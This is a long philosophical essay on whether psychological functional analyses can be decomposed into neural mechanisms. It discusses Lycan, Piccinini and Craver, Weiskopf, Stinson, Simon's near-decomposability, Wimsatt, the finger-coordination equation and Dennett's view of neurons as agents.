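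Johnson's example works the same way. A gene that codes for a protein carries its information in triplets of DNA bases, most of which specify one amino acid each. A biologist can divide the carrier of information into these smaller carriers, divide the DNA into shorter segments, and identify each smaller carrier with a shorter segment. The gene is still the DNA and does not have it as a part, but the biologist can move to a lower level because there are further identities there.

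Johnson also sets too strict a requirement when he says that, on Lycan's view, a face recogniser would have to be a physical device that is "not just a collection of neurobiological entities". A heart is a collection of cells organised to pump blood. Lycan should find a set of neurons organised to recognise faces just as acceptable, wherever in the brain they are.

The reply therefore shows that identifying a capacity with neural activity need not interrupt the decomposition, but it succeeds for a given capacity only if the tasks that make up the capacity can also be identified with the activity of particular neurons. A psychologist who divides face recognition into coding, comparing and looking up would have to find that some of the neurons do the coding, others the comparing and others the looking up. If only the capacity as a whole could be identified with neural activity, the division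 into tasks would stop there and a separate division into cells would begin. Johnson's diagram depicts roughly this, with two lines that meet at the cells. Lycan needs the lines to meet repeatedly. Whether Johnson or Lycan is right is mostly an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one capacity to another.

### Functional analyses as unfinished mechanisms

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver expect the two divisions to correspond. In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), they argue that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, a description that omits some of a mechanism's structure. Once researchers fill in the missing structure, the analysis becomes a full mechanistic explanation. An early announcement of the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, concludes that psychologists and neuroscientists describe aspects of the same mechanisms.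 Piccinini and Craver apply the thesis to Cummins's analyses of tasks, to explanations by inner states such as beliefs, and to box-and-arrow diagrams.

Part of their case rests on what they call direct constraints. *Reconciling New Mechanism and Psychological Explanation* (De Vivo, 2016) quotes their definition, on which a functional analysis directly constrains a mechanistic explanation if it restricts which components, organised in which ways, could have the capacities it describes. A mechanistic explanation can restrict functional analyses in the same way.

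Cummins's multiplying machines illustrate the idea. A machine that multiplies by repeated addition needs some way to count its additions, and one that works digit by digit needs some way to store a carried digit. An engineer who opens a machine and finds nothing that could keep count has good reason to reject the claim that it adds repeatedly. Proposing either analysis therefore implies something, though not much, about the machine's insides.

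Piccinini and Craver also argue that the analysis describes the system only if its tasks are linked to components. Without that link, they ask, what would make the tasks part of the system's real causal structure rather than "arbitrary partitions of the system's capacities"?

However, a functional description may constrain the brain's structure only loosely. Piccinini and Craver discuss the difference between beliefs and desires, which have different effects on what people do. A brain could keep them in separate stores, or in one store with a tag on each to mark which it is. Weiskopf, in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, uses the example to show how little the functional distinction tells us about the brain. The distinction does rule out a brain with no way to tell the two apart, but a description that excludes some arrangements is not automatically an incomplete description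 of the actual one. For example, the fact that a bridge can carry forty tonnes rules out a bridge made of paper, but stating that fact is not a sketch of the girders.

De Vivo makes the related objection that mutual constraint between two sets of properties does not show that an explanation in terms of one has to mention the other. He accepts that psychologists describe mechanisms, but argues that their explanations can still be autonomous because they answer different why-questions from neuroscientists' explanations.

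A more recent reply, *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument*, traces the dispute to the nature of tasks. If what makes something a certain task does not depend on mechanisms, then functional analysis is distinct from mechanistic explanation. Multiplication fits this view well, since arithmetic determines what counts as multiplying. Remembering a place fits less well, because researchers who studied mice without NMDA receptors had to reconsider what the task was.

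### A model with parts that the brain lacks

Daniel Weiskopf's main argument against the thesis is that some models explain well even though their components do not correspond to parts of the brain. One of his examples in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* is JIM, a model of object recognition that John Hummel and Irving Biederman published in 1992. It builds on Biederman's hypothesis that people recognise objects through simple three-dimensional shapes he called geons, such as blocks, cylinders and cones.

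JIM is a network with seven layers. Suppose it receives a line drawing of a mug. The first layer represents the edges. The second finds the points where edges meet, the axes of symmetry and the filled regions. From these, the third computes attributes such as size, orientation and whether an axis is straight or curved. One set of attributes describes an upright cylinder and another describes a curved tube. The fourth and fifth layers compute how the two shapes are related, which matters because the object might be a bucket if the tube were above the cylinder. The sixth represents each shape together with its relations, here a tube beside a cylinder. The seventh adds up this activity over time to identify the object.

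The network must also keep track of which attributes go together, or it might give the cylinder the tube's curved axis. It does this by making the cells that represent the same shape fire at the same moment. Hummel and Biederman connected these cells by "fast enabling links", along which signals travel infinitely fast. They acknowledged that no real system has infinitely fast signals and that the task does not require them.

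Like people, JIM recognises an object about as well when its picture is larger, mirror-reversed or in a different position, but does worse when the picture is rotated in its own plane.

Weiskopf points out that the brain may have no separate maps for the corners, axes and filled regions that JIM's second layer finds. Several stages of neural processing may come between finding edges and finding corners. Distant brain regions seem to synchronise their activity, but they have no special fibres for doing so, and no fibres are infinitely fast. If every component of a good model had to correspond to a part of the brain, JIM would fail. Yet psychologists can use it to work out how recognition would change if the picture or the processing changed, which is what they want from an explanation.

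He finds the same thing in Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter's model of how people understand sentences, which includes a limited quantity of "activation" that different processes draw on. In the brain, this one quantity corresponds to a mixture of things, including the working of neurotransmitters, the metabolic supply and the state of the connections between neurons.

A mechanist could reply that JIM is obviously a sketch. Hummel and Biederman did not explain how vision finds axes of symmetry, and supplied the axes by hand when they ran the program. Weiskopf accepts that this is a gap for later researchers to fill. He thinks the fast links are different, because Hummel and Biederman expected to need them in future versions and did not regard them as placeholders.

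Whether the links are a gap seems to depend on the question. The model can be a finished explanation of why people struggle with rotated pictures, because the speed of the links doesn't matter to that question as long as the real process is fast enough. But it can be only a sketch of how the brain keeps the mug's handle apart from its body, because it shows that cells fire together without explaining what makes them do so.

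### Filling in boxes without leaving psychology

Weiskopf distinguishes two ways to improve an incomplete model. Researchers can add detail at the same level, or they can go down a level and explain how the model's components work. Piccinini and Craver's thesis requires that psychologists could not supply the missing detail in psychological terms. This is a stronger claim than the unsurprising one that current psychological models lack detail.

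His example is working memory, which people use to keep a telephone number in mind. One component of Alan Baddeley's model is the phonological loop, which consists of a short-term store for sounds and a process of inner speech that refreshes them. People find it harder to remember "man, cat, map, cab, can" in order than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", but similarity of meaning makes no such difference. This suggests that the store holds words by their sound. If people have to keep repeating an irrelevant word while they read the list, the effect of similar sounds disappears. In the model, this happens because written words can enter the store only through inner speech, which the repetition occupies.

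Psychologists learned all this by changing the words and the task, without having to locate the store in the brain. The results are evidence about the format of the store and how words get into it, so they fill in two of the boxes. Weiskopf concludes that the components of such a model can be real causes even if the model doesn't specify their location or shape. He compares them to the controls of a machine, because changing one has a large, specific and systematic effect on what the person does.

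Weiskopf also rejects the idea that an explanation is incomplete until everything it mentions has been explained. We can explain that a window broke because a stone hit it without giving the stone's history. If explanations had to continue downwards, neuroscientists' explanations would be sketches too, since they usually stop far above fundamental physics. Piccinini and Craver answer that anyone who accepts an explanation that need not match the system's lower levels accepts that explanation simply ends there. Weiskopf replies that someone can still explain how the brain implements the phonological loop, but that this is separate from explaining why similar-sounding words are hard to remember.

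### How scattered can a part be?

Mechanists can answer the examples more directly by saying that parts need not be compact. Piccinini and Craver allow that a structural component might be "so distributed and diffuse as to defy tidy structural description". Stuart Glennan similarly counts cognitive models as mechanistic because they describe parts, how those parts are arranged and how they affect one another, even if the parts are spread widely through the brain. On this view, each of JIM's layers could correspond to a scattered population of neurons.

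Weiskopf thinks this empties the thesis of content. Standard examples of mechanisms, such as the sodium channel, work because of the location and shape of their parts. If anything in the brain that has the right effect can be a part, every causal explanation of a complex system becomes mechanistic. Franklin-Hall (2016) objects more broadly, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, that the requirements mechanists propose fail to separate acceptable explanations from unacceptable ones. In her view, mechanists have not got beyond the slogan that some explanations show how things work.

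The complaint is fair against a mechanist who says only that there must be some part or other. But "part" could have some content without requiring compactness. Immunologists treat white blood cells as components of the immune system even though the cells are scattered throughout the body. They can recognise these cells by their surface molecules, count them and destroy them, so they don't have to define them as whatever fights infection. A mechanist could similarly require that the neurons that store sounds, wherever they are, be identifiable by something besides that function, such as their connections, chemistry or patterns of firing. With this requirement, Piccinini and Craver's thesis is definite enough that it could turn out to be false.

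### The attention filter and the sodium channel

The philosopher Catherine Stinson tests the thesis against history. If psychological models are sketches of mechanisms, they should develop as sketches do in neuroscience.

The sodium channel is a good example of how that happens. Around 1980, diagrams showed its gate as little more than a blob with a dotted outline, because nobody knew what it was. Researchers proposed many possible gates, and a later textbook by Bertil Hille illustrates twelve, including ones that swing, slide, twist or pinch shut. The channel turned out to have two gates. One, which stops the flow of sodium soon after it starts, works like a ball on a chain, with a loop of the channel's own protein plugging the pore.

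Donald Broadbent's 1958 model of attention also has a filter. He wanted to explain why people who hear a different message in each ear can follow one and block out the other. In his model, sounds enter a brief store, and the filter selects one stream and passes it to a channel of limited capacity. Anne Treisman revised the model in 1960 because people often notice their own name in a message they are ignoring. Her filter weakens the other streams without blocking them completely. In 1977, Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider added a separate route for controlled processing, since some tasks interfere with each other and others run automatically.

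In those two decades, the model became more detailed and more accurate, but nobody listed the ways a neural filter might twist or pinch. Psychologists revised how information flowed through the model without specifying what carried it. Researchers in fields from reading to advertising relied on the revised model as an explanation of attention, and Stinson infers that they regarded it as more than a sketch. The model's history also fits Weiskopf's distinction, since all these improvements stayed at one level.

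Neuroscientists eventually used the model to look for mechanisms. In 2003, Schneider and Jason Chein used evidence from brain scans to match the boxes of a later version to brain regions. Stinson is cautious about such matches. Brain activity differs somewhere between almost any two tasks, so a scan can show a bright spot for each box even if no part of the brain does the job the box describes.

Piccinini and Craver could reply that psychologists' practice does not determine what a complete explanation requires. Broadbent himself hoped that physiologists would one day recognise his filter in the brain, and he had few ways to look for it in 1958. The history is therefore much weaker evidence against the claim that psychologists ought to treat their models as sketches than against the claim that they do.

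Stinson also partly disagrees with Weiskopf. He denies that most cognitive models describe mechanisms, whereas she thinks they can describe mechanisms whose entities are not parts of the brain in any neat sense. For example, a bottleneck can explain why information gets lost, whatever the information passes through. She expects psychological and neural explanations to overlap in places but not to form a single hierarchy. If she is right, a capacity could have one mechanism at the psychological level and another at the neural level, and Lycan still could not get from one to the other by decomposition.

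### What would count as evidence?

The phonological loop model suggests a test. According to the model, similar-sounding words get confused in the store, which spoken words enter directly and written words enter only through inner speech. Disrupting only the neurons for inner speech should therefore remove the effect of similar sounds for written words but not for spoken ones, while disrupting only the neurons for the store should remove it for both.

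If researchers found two populations of neurons with exactly these effects, and could recognise each by its connections or chemistry, the psychologists' division of the loop would also be a division of the brain. This would favour Piccinini and Craver, and give Lycan one of the matches he needs. He would also need matches at lower levels, for example between the tasks that make up storing a sound and smaller groups of neurons within the store.

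Suppose instead that every disruption of the store impaired inner speech to the same degree, although psychologists could still affect the two separately by changing the words and the task. If methods that can detect scattered populations of neurons confirmed this, it would support Weiskopf and Stinson, because the loop would still explain people's mistakes even though its two components had no separate neural parts. It would also support Johnson, because researchers could identify only the activity of the whole loop with the activity of neurons.

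Neither result would be easy to establish. Guy Van Orden and colleagues collected evidence that some pattern of brain damage will separate almost any two supposed functions. Patients who have lost one ability and kept another therefore support the model only if their losses follow the pattern it predicts. Failing to find separate populations is also weak evidence until researchers have methods that would detect them if they existed.

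The evidence is mixed. Bradley Love and Todd Gureckis proposed a partial match between brain regions and the parts of SUSTAIN, a model of how people learn categories by grouping similar examples into clusters. They suggested that the hippocampus forms new clusters, the perirhinal cortex detects whether something is familiar, and the prefrontal cortex directs storage and retrieval. Weiskopf objects that each of these regions does many other things, and that the match leaves out the store of examples, which is probably spread widely across the cortex. The missing store is the more serious problem, because the model explains categorisation mainly by comparing new things with what is in it. A mechanist can more easily accept that the regions do other things, since one part of a mechanism can have several functions.

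Finding the parts would show that the psychological explanation had been incomplete only if the neural details improved the answers to psychologists' own questions. Piccinini and Craver would have a strong case if the neurons of the store lost sounds in a way that no purely psychological version of the model could capture, and this explained mistakes people make that the model had predicted incorrectly. If the details explained only how the store works, without changing any prediction about remembering words, Weiskopf could reasonably say that the psychologists had already explained what they set out to explain.

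## When can a system be divided into separate parts at all?

Researchers can disrupt the neurons that store sounds without disturbing inner speech only if the two can change separately. In some systems, every part affects every other so strongly that changing one changes them all. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) described systems whose parts interact weakly enough that scientists can study them one at a time and allow for the interactions later.

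### Rooms and cubicles

Simon's example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Well-insulated walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

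Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through their aggregate behaviour. Once the temperatures of the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change.

The smallest version has two rooms with two cubicles each. Each temperature *x*ᵢ changes according to

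d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ),

so each cubicle gains heat from warmer cubicles and loses it to cooler ones. The coupling *w*ᵢⱼ is *a* for two cubicles in the same room and *b* for two in different rooms. For the first cubicle, this gives

d*x*₁/d*t* = *a*(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *b*(*x*₃ − *x*₁) + *b*(*x*₄ − *x*₁).

If we subtract the corresponding equation for *x*₂, the temperatures in the other room cancel out:

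d(*x*₁ − *x*₂)/d*t* = −(2*a* + 2*b*)(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

A temperature difference within a room therefore shrinks at rate 2*a* + 2*b*, whatever the temperatures in the other room. The difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks at rate 4*b*.

Suppose the first room's cubicles start at 24 and 16 degrees and the second room's at 12 and 8, so that the averages are 20 and 10. With time in hours and *a* = 1, the results for two values of *b* are:

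| | *b* = 0.01 | *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which differences within a room shrink | 2.02 | 3 |
| Rate at which the difference between rooms shrinks | 0.04 | 2 |
| Difference within the first room after two hours (8 degrees at the start) | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Difference between the rooms' averages after two hours (10 degrees at the start) | 9.2 | 0.18 |

With weak coupling between the rooms, the building soon behaves like two objects, one warm and one cool. It has two levels, with fast changes inside each room and slow changes between rooms. With the stronger coupling, the rooms reach a common temperature almost as fast as the cubicles within each room do, so there is no long period when each room can be described by one temperature but the rooms still differ.

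Even in the second case, the link between two cubicles in the same room is twice as strong as any link between rooms. But each cubicle has two links to the other room, which together are as strong as its one link inside. Links between rooms can add up in this way even when each is very weak. If a building had a hundred of these two-cubicle rooms, all linked to one another with *b* = 0.01, the two rates would be 3.98 and 2. The levels would hardly separate, although each link within a room would be a hundred times stronger than any link between rooms.

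A neuron can have thousands of connections, so comparing single connections is not enough to show that a brain is nearly decomposable. Neuroscientists also cannot identify the groups just by seeing which neurons are close together because, as Simon notes, nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances.

### Why Simon expected nature to be like this

Simon thought that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but that many systems in nature are. He argued for this with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora first builds stable assemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the assembly he is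 working on.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch in 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of his attempts, or about 44 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he finishes each in 0.99¹⁰ of his attempts, or about nine in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long.

According to a list of questions about the paper from MIT, Nancy Lynch pointed out that the calculation is wrong, though the answer is off by only a factor of two. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, a watchmaker must on average try to add a part

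(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / (*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

times to complete an assembly of *n* parts. That comes to about 2.3 million attempts for Tempus's watch and 1,170 for all of Hora's assemblies, a ratio of roughly 2,000.

Simon applied the argument to evolution. Simple things combine at random, and stable combinations last long enough to become parts of bigger ones. Complex systems with stable intermediate forms therefore evolve much faster than those without, so we should expect most complex systems we find to have them. He did not take the numbers seriously as estimates of evolutionary time. He also gave chemical evidence that forces differ in strength from one level to the next. A typical covalent bond, which joins atoms within a molecule, takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole to break, while a hydrogen bond takes about 10.

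However, the watchmaker story is about how things get built, while near-decomposability is about how they behave afterwards. The parts of Hora's finished watch could interact as strongly as those of Tempus's. Richard Levins and William Wimsatt pointed out that once parts have joined, they can specialise and adapt to one another, which makes the whole less decomposable. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, were once independent organisms, but nobody can now understand how they work without considering the rest of the cell.

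The argument is even weaker for brains, because the hippocampus never existed on its own before joining the cortex. Each ancestor's simpler brain only had to work, so newer and older tissue could still have come to depend heavily on each other.

Simon also suggested that complex systems without a hierarchy may largely escape our understanding, because working out how they behave would take more memory and calculation than we can manage. If so, scientists may describe so many hierarchies partly because hierarchical systems are easier to understand.

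### Between a sum and a tangle

At one extreme, the parts of a system don't have to interact at all, and the whole just adds them up. Wimsatt proposed four conditions for a property of a whole to be aggregative in this sense:

1. Exchanging parts for one another does not change the property.
2. Adding or removing parts changes only how much of the property there is.
3. Taking the whole apart and putting it back together differently does not change the property.
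4. The parts do not strengthen or inhibit one another's contributions.

The mass of a bag of coins meets all four conditions for practical purposes. The activity of a patch of retina fails the last condition, because active neurons there inhibit their neighbours. Suppose two neighbouring cells would each fire 10 times a second alone, and each reduces the other's rate by a fifth of its own firing rate. Together they settle at about 8.3 times a second each, so the pair fires about 16.7 times a second instead of 20.

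Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, calls a property emergent if it fails one or more of these conditions. The oscillation of an electronic circuit is an example. An engineer can build an oscillator by connecting an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way, although none of these parts oscillates alone. She can still calculate the oscillator's frequency from the properties of the parts and how they are connected. Emergence in this sense is therefore compatible with explaining a whole by its parts, and Craver uses the term in this sense for levels of mechanisms.

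Levins had distinguished aggregates from two kinds of organised system in 1970. Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, and the following chapter of their book, developed the distinction:

| Kind of system | What difference does organisation make? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | Almost none | A moving herd, approximately |
| Component | It affects what the whole does, but each part works much as it would alone | An engineer's circuit |
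| Integrated | It also affects what each part does | A cell's metabolism |

Component systems are the ones Simon called nearly decomposable. An engineer can test a resistor on the bench and use the result to predict what it will do in a radio. A biochemist who isolates an enzyme can't be as confident that it will act the same way in the cell, where other substances may speed it up or slow it down.

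Mechanisms fall between mere sums of parts and systems so integrated that nobody can tell their parts apart. A mechanism must be organised, which rules out mere sums, and it must have parts whose activities researchers can identify. Those activities may change when a researcher removes the part from the system, so a mechanism can be less than nearly decomposable, although it will then be harder to discover.

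*Constraint-based reasoning in cell biology* (2024) describes "guided decomposition", in which cell biologists define a molecular explanation in relation to natural boundaries in the cell. They avoid studying well-understood molecules apart from what they do in a living cell.

### Dividing first and checking later

Scientists usually have to start dividing a system before they know whether it is decomposable. Bechtel and Richardson describe two strategies. In decomposition, a researcher assumes that the system's activity results from a few simpler operations that interact very little. In localisation, she identifies these operations with the activities of particular components, which may be spread out in space. Both are heuristics, rules of thumb that save effort but can fail.

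In one of Simon's examples, a safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who can only test complete combinations would need to try about fifty billion billion of them on average. But if each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, he needs only about 500 trials on average, because he can solve each dial separately. A scientist who assumes that a system's parts work independently is likewise hoping to study each part separately.

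If researchers wrongly assume that a system divides into separate parts, their experiments can still give clear but misleading results. Bechtel and Richardson borrow an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory. If removing a resistor makes a radio hum, someone might conclude that the resistor's function is to suppress hums. The experiment shows that the resistor makes a difference, but not what it contributes when the radio is working normally.

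Justus Liebig's theory of nutrition is an example of a failed decomposition. In 1842, he proposed a complete series of chemical changes by which animals turn food into waste. He knew the chemical composition of both, and because food is more complex, he assumed that animals only break it down. His theory fitted the data he used, but Claude Bernard later showed that animals also synthesise substances they need. Liebig had left out a whole class of operations, and he could not have detected the omission from the composition of food and waste.

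Biochemists continued to divide metabolism into reactions, but they needed a different list of reactions because their earlier decomposition was wrong. Later they also had to revise their account of how the reactions fit together. In the early twentieth century, researchers such as Carl Neuberg and Torsten Thunberg treated metabolism as a sequence of steps. The discovery of coenzymes, which link reactions and help adjust the breakdown of food to the work a cell is doing, showed that metabolism was far more integrated than they had assumed.

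Researchers notice such failures only if their models can represent the missing interactions. Wimsatt describes biologists who modelled natural selection between groups of organisms by starting with genes and individuals. They made the usual simplifying assumptions, one of which was equivalent to assuming that groups did not exist. In their models, selection between groups then had no significant effect. A neuroscientist who averages away the interactions between two brain regions could similarly conclude that the regions work independently.

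### An equation for two fingers

Some philosophers and scientists think that dynamical models can explain what a system does without dividing it into parts. Their best-known example comes from experiments by Scott Kelso, in which volunteers moved both index fingers from side to side in time. At low speeds, people can move both fingers inwards and then both outwards, or move one inwards as the other moves outwards. If they start with the second pattern and speed up, they switch involuntarily to the first, and they usually don't switch back when they slow down.

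In 1985, Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with a single variable, φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 degrees when the fingers move inwards together and 180 degrees when one moves inwards as the other moves outwards. Their equation is

dφ/d*t* = −*A* sin φ − 2*B* sin 2φ,

where *A* and *B* are positive and the ratio *B*/*A* falls as the fingers move faster.

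To find out when a pattern is stable, we can ask what happens to a small deviation δ from it:

- Near 0 degrees, dδ/d*t* = −(*A* + 4*B*)δ, so the deviation always shrinks.
- Near 180 degrees, dδ/d*t* = (*A* − 4*B*)δ, so the deviation shrinks only if *B*/*A* is greater than ¼.

For example, let *A* be 1. If *B* is 0.5, deviations from the 180-degree pattern shrink at rate 1. If *B* is 0.2, they grow at rate 0.2, and the fingers move towards the 0-degree pattern, the only stable one left. The equation also explains why people don't switch back when they slow down. The 180-degree pattern becomes stable again, but the 0-degree pattern is still stable too, so nothing drives the fingers away from it. The equation implies that, just before the switch, people should take longer to recover from small disturbances, which experimenters later confirmed.

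Nothing in the equation refers to a muscle, neuron or brain region. In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver argued that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if at least some of its variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of a mechanism, and the relations between those variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. By that standard, the finger equation describes the phenomenon precisely but does not explain it.

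In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (2013), Silberstein and Chemero oppose the wider claim that all biological explanations, including dynamical ones, must ultimately rest on mechanisms. They argue that localisation and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both. Mechanists must therefore either accept these as counterexamples or stretch their idea of a mechanism to include them. A follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, attributes the failures of localisation and decomposition to the parts' dependence on context and to constraints that act on the whole system.

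The finger equation seems to explain more than Kaplan and Craver allow. It explains why people switch in one direction but not the other, because it shows which patterns are stable at each speed. But it doesn't explain why *B*/*A* falls as people speed up, or what makes one finger's movement affect the other's. Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey found a similar switch in 1990 when two people watched each other and swung their legs in time. The same kind of equation can therefore describe limbs that one nervous system coordinates and limbs that two people coordinate by sight. This makes it widely useful, but it also means it can't show how either kind of coordination works.

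Haken, Kelso and Bunz also derived the equation from a model with two interacting oscillators, one for each hand, so the equation does not show that finger coordination cannot be decomposed. The oscillators are the model's parts, and φ is the difference in phase between them. If many details of the parts stop mattering in the long run, we should expect a simple equation for the whole.

Silberstein and Chemero would have a stronger case if researchers had looked for separable parts with suitable methods and failed to find them. Even then, showing dependence on context would not be enough, because the parts of an integrated system also depend on context. Researchers would have to show that no way of dividing the system, even into scattered parts, helped to explain what it does.

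Whether the brain is decomposable, or nearly so, is unsettled. Anderson grants that explanation by components would suit such a brain, but he thinks the brain is a massive network of hierarchies that cut across one another and change over time. He argues that neuroscientists need a more flexible framework to explain it.

### Lycan's homunculi in a network

Connectionist networks raise the problem in a simpler form. They consist of many simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths, or weights. Researchers usually train the network by adjusting the weights and don't assign a task to each unit. Lycan discussed such networks in *Homuncular functionalism meets PDP* (1991). PDP, or parallel distributed processing, is another name for connectionism.

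Lycan's description of a system as a team of specialised but less talented homunculi can be extended to a network whose units only add up their inputs and pass on a result, since that takes minimal talent. But it is harder to say what the units specialise in.

A simple network has one output unit and two inputs, whose connections have weights 3 and 1. The output is three times the first input plus the second, so the inputs (1, 1) produce 4 and the inputs (1, −1) produce 2. If a researcher cuts the second connection, both pairs produce 3, and both answers are wrong. Each answer depends on both weights, so neither connection stores an answer by itself. We can't divide the network into one homunculus that remembers the first answer and another that remembers the second, even though we know exactly what each connection does.

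Larger networks may still contain groups of units that do recognisable jobs, such as detecting edges or combining them into shapes. If units interacted much more strongly within these groups than between them, Lycan could treat each group as a homunculus and divide it again. A network can be connectionist with or without such groups, so researchers have to look for them in each trained network, as they now do with language models.

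Lycan described homuncular functionalism as a metaphysics inspired by an epistemology, meaning a theory of what minds are that grew out of a programme for explaining them. The theory could still be true of a network without intermediate groups, because the network's capacity could consist in what its mindless units do together. But the programme was supposed to make intelligence understandable by dividing it into a few simpler jobs at a time, and here it would have to go straight from the whole capacity to perhaps millions of additions and multiplications. By Cummins's standards this would be an excellent analysis, because the parts are very simple and their organisation is very complex, but nobody could follow it.

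## Do analyses that start from behaviour and from neurons meet?

Lycan and Dennett start with something a whole person can do and divide it into parts. A neuroscientist can instead start with cells, find out what groups of them do, and work upwards. If a capacity belongs to one hierarchy that runs from psychology to neurons, both routes should lead to the same intermediate parts. A psychologist's memory store, for example, should turn out to be one of the neuroscientist's groups of cells.

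### Dennett's enterprising neurons

Dennett originally expected his decomposition to reach mindless parts at the level of neurons. In Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), he regretted calling the homunculi a committee, because the word suggests a cooperative bureaucracy. The blog post *Neuronal marketplace* (2008) quotes his alternative view that most cells in the body probably do fixed jobs without competing, like sterile worker ants, but brain cells compete in a kind of market for the energy and raw materials they need.

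Dennett repeated this revision in his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). In *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, Gessell and De Brigard (2018) quote him as saying that neurons have "more enterprising and idiosyncratic roles than the obedient clerks" he once imagined. He now finds mindless parts only inside neurons, such as the motor proteins that move material around the cell. In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, he still calls the brain a computer, though one very different from a laptop.

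Dennett distinguishes two ways of explaining what something does. From the design stance, we explain it by what its parts are for, as we would an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals. He used to think the design stance was enough for neurons, but now thinks explaining them may require the intentional stance.

Gessell and De Brigard support him with evidence that neurons are not simple switches. Neurons can signal across synapses and through direct links called gap junctions, and they can release transmitter into the surrounding space to influence whole circuits. They also exchange RNA, which may change cells that are not active at the time. Some neurons seem to carry signals about more than one stimulus at once.

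This evidence shows that neurons are complicated, but not that they have goals. The weather is also complicated, and nobody explains it in terms of goals. Dennett gives a better reason for attributing goals to neurons, which is that they descend from single-celled organisms that had to keep themselves alive. Even if he is right, the regress of homunculi still ends, but one level below the neuron.

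### A network that predicts something else

Gessell and De Brigard think the revision causes more trouble than Dennett realised. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A psychologist who analyses memory from above divides it into tasks that matter to remembering, such as encoding and retrieving.
2. If neurons were mindless, a researcher who understood all their interactions could in principle build up from them to these tasks. In 1978, Dennett advised against starting with neurons only because there were too many of them and their interactions were too complex.
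3. If neurons are agents, we have to describe them by their goals, and such a description mentions only what matters to the neurons themselves.
4. What matters to a neuron or a network of neurons may not matter to the person.
5. Therefore, a researcher who starts from neurons may find units whose functions appear nowhere in the analysis from above.

Gessell and De Brigard illustrate this with predictive coding, a theory on which networks in the brain predict their own input and adjust their predictions when those predictions are wrong. Neuroscientists might find that a network's function is to predict a certain property *P* and check whether it is present. They might then identify a larger network that contains this one, and assign the larger network a function too. Gessell and De Brigard ask why *P* should appear anywhere in a psychologist's analysis of memory.

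They do not say what *P* is, but an invented case makes the possibilities clearer. Let *P* be a change in the scene within the next half-second, and suppose the network gives this a probability of 0.1. If nothing changes, its error is 0.1. If a door flies open, its error is 0.9. What this means for the analysis of memory depends on what the error does next:

- If the error has no effect on what the person remembers, the network is not a component of memory, and psychologists are right to leave *P* out.
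- If large errors make other cells store what is happening, the network is part of the encoder. Psychologists can add *P* one level down, when they explain how the encoder selects what to store.
- If this network and most of the others involved take part in both encoding and retrieval, the two tasks do not belong to separate groups of cells. They could still be two things that the same cells do at different times, but dividing memory into tasks would not divide the brain into parts.

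Only the last case is a serious mismatch. Gessell and De Brigard write of a "possible mismatch" and do not show that any real network is like this. They do show that Dennett's top-down method cannot guarantee a match with the units that neuroscientists find.

This conclusion doesn't depend much on whether neurons are agents, because the possible mismatch between groups of neurons and psychological tasks comes from what the groups compute. A worker on Cummins's assembly line may care only about his wages, but his function on the line is still to fit doors. Similarly, a neuron could compete for energy and, by doing so, help to store a sound. Conversely, neurons without any goals could form groups that match no psychological task.

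A mismatch would affect how neuroscientists interpret brain scans. If a network becomes active while someone memorises a list, researchers would have to decide whether to describe the network as encoding words or predicting *P*. Gessell and De Brigard suggest that neuroscientists may be able to do no more than find the best mapping, or several good mappings, between mental processes and the brain.

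### Two hierarchies for one pair of neurons

Working upwards from neurons may not produce a single hierarchy. In *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, Dewhurst and Isaac (2021) criticise what they call local hierarchy realism, the view that once we have chosen a phenomenon, there is a fact about which parts belong at which level of its mechanism. This view is much weaker than Oppenheim and Putnam's claim that all of nature has the same layers.

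Dewhurst and Isaac argue that we need to know a system's function before we can divide it into relevant parts. The gears of a grandfather clock are relevant if its function is to keep time, but other properties matter if people use it as a doorstop.

A function also determines which interactions matter. Craver and Bechtel hold that causes act only within a level, so any two things that interact in the relevant way must be on the same level. Structural analysis then places their parts below them and the wholes they make up above them. But a mechanism involves several functions, which need not all lead to the same arrangement of levels.

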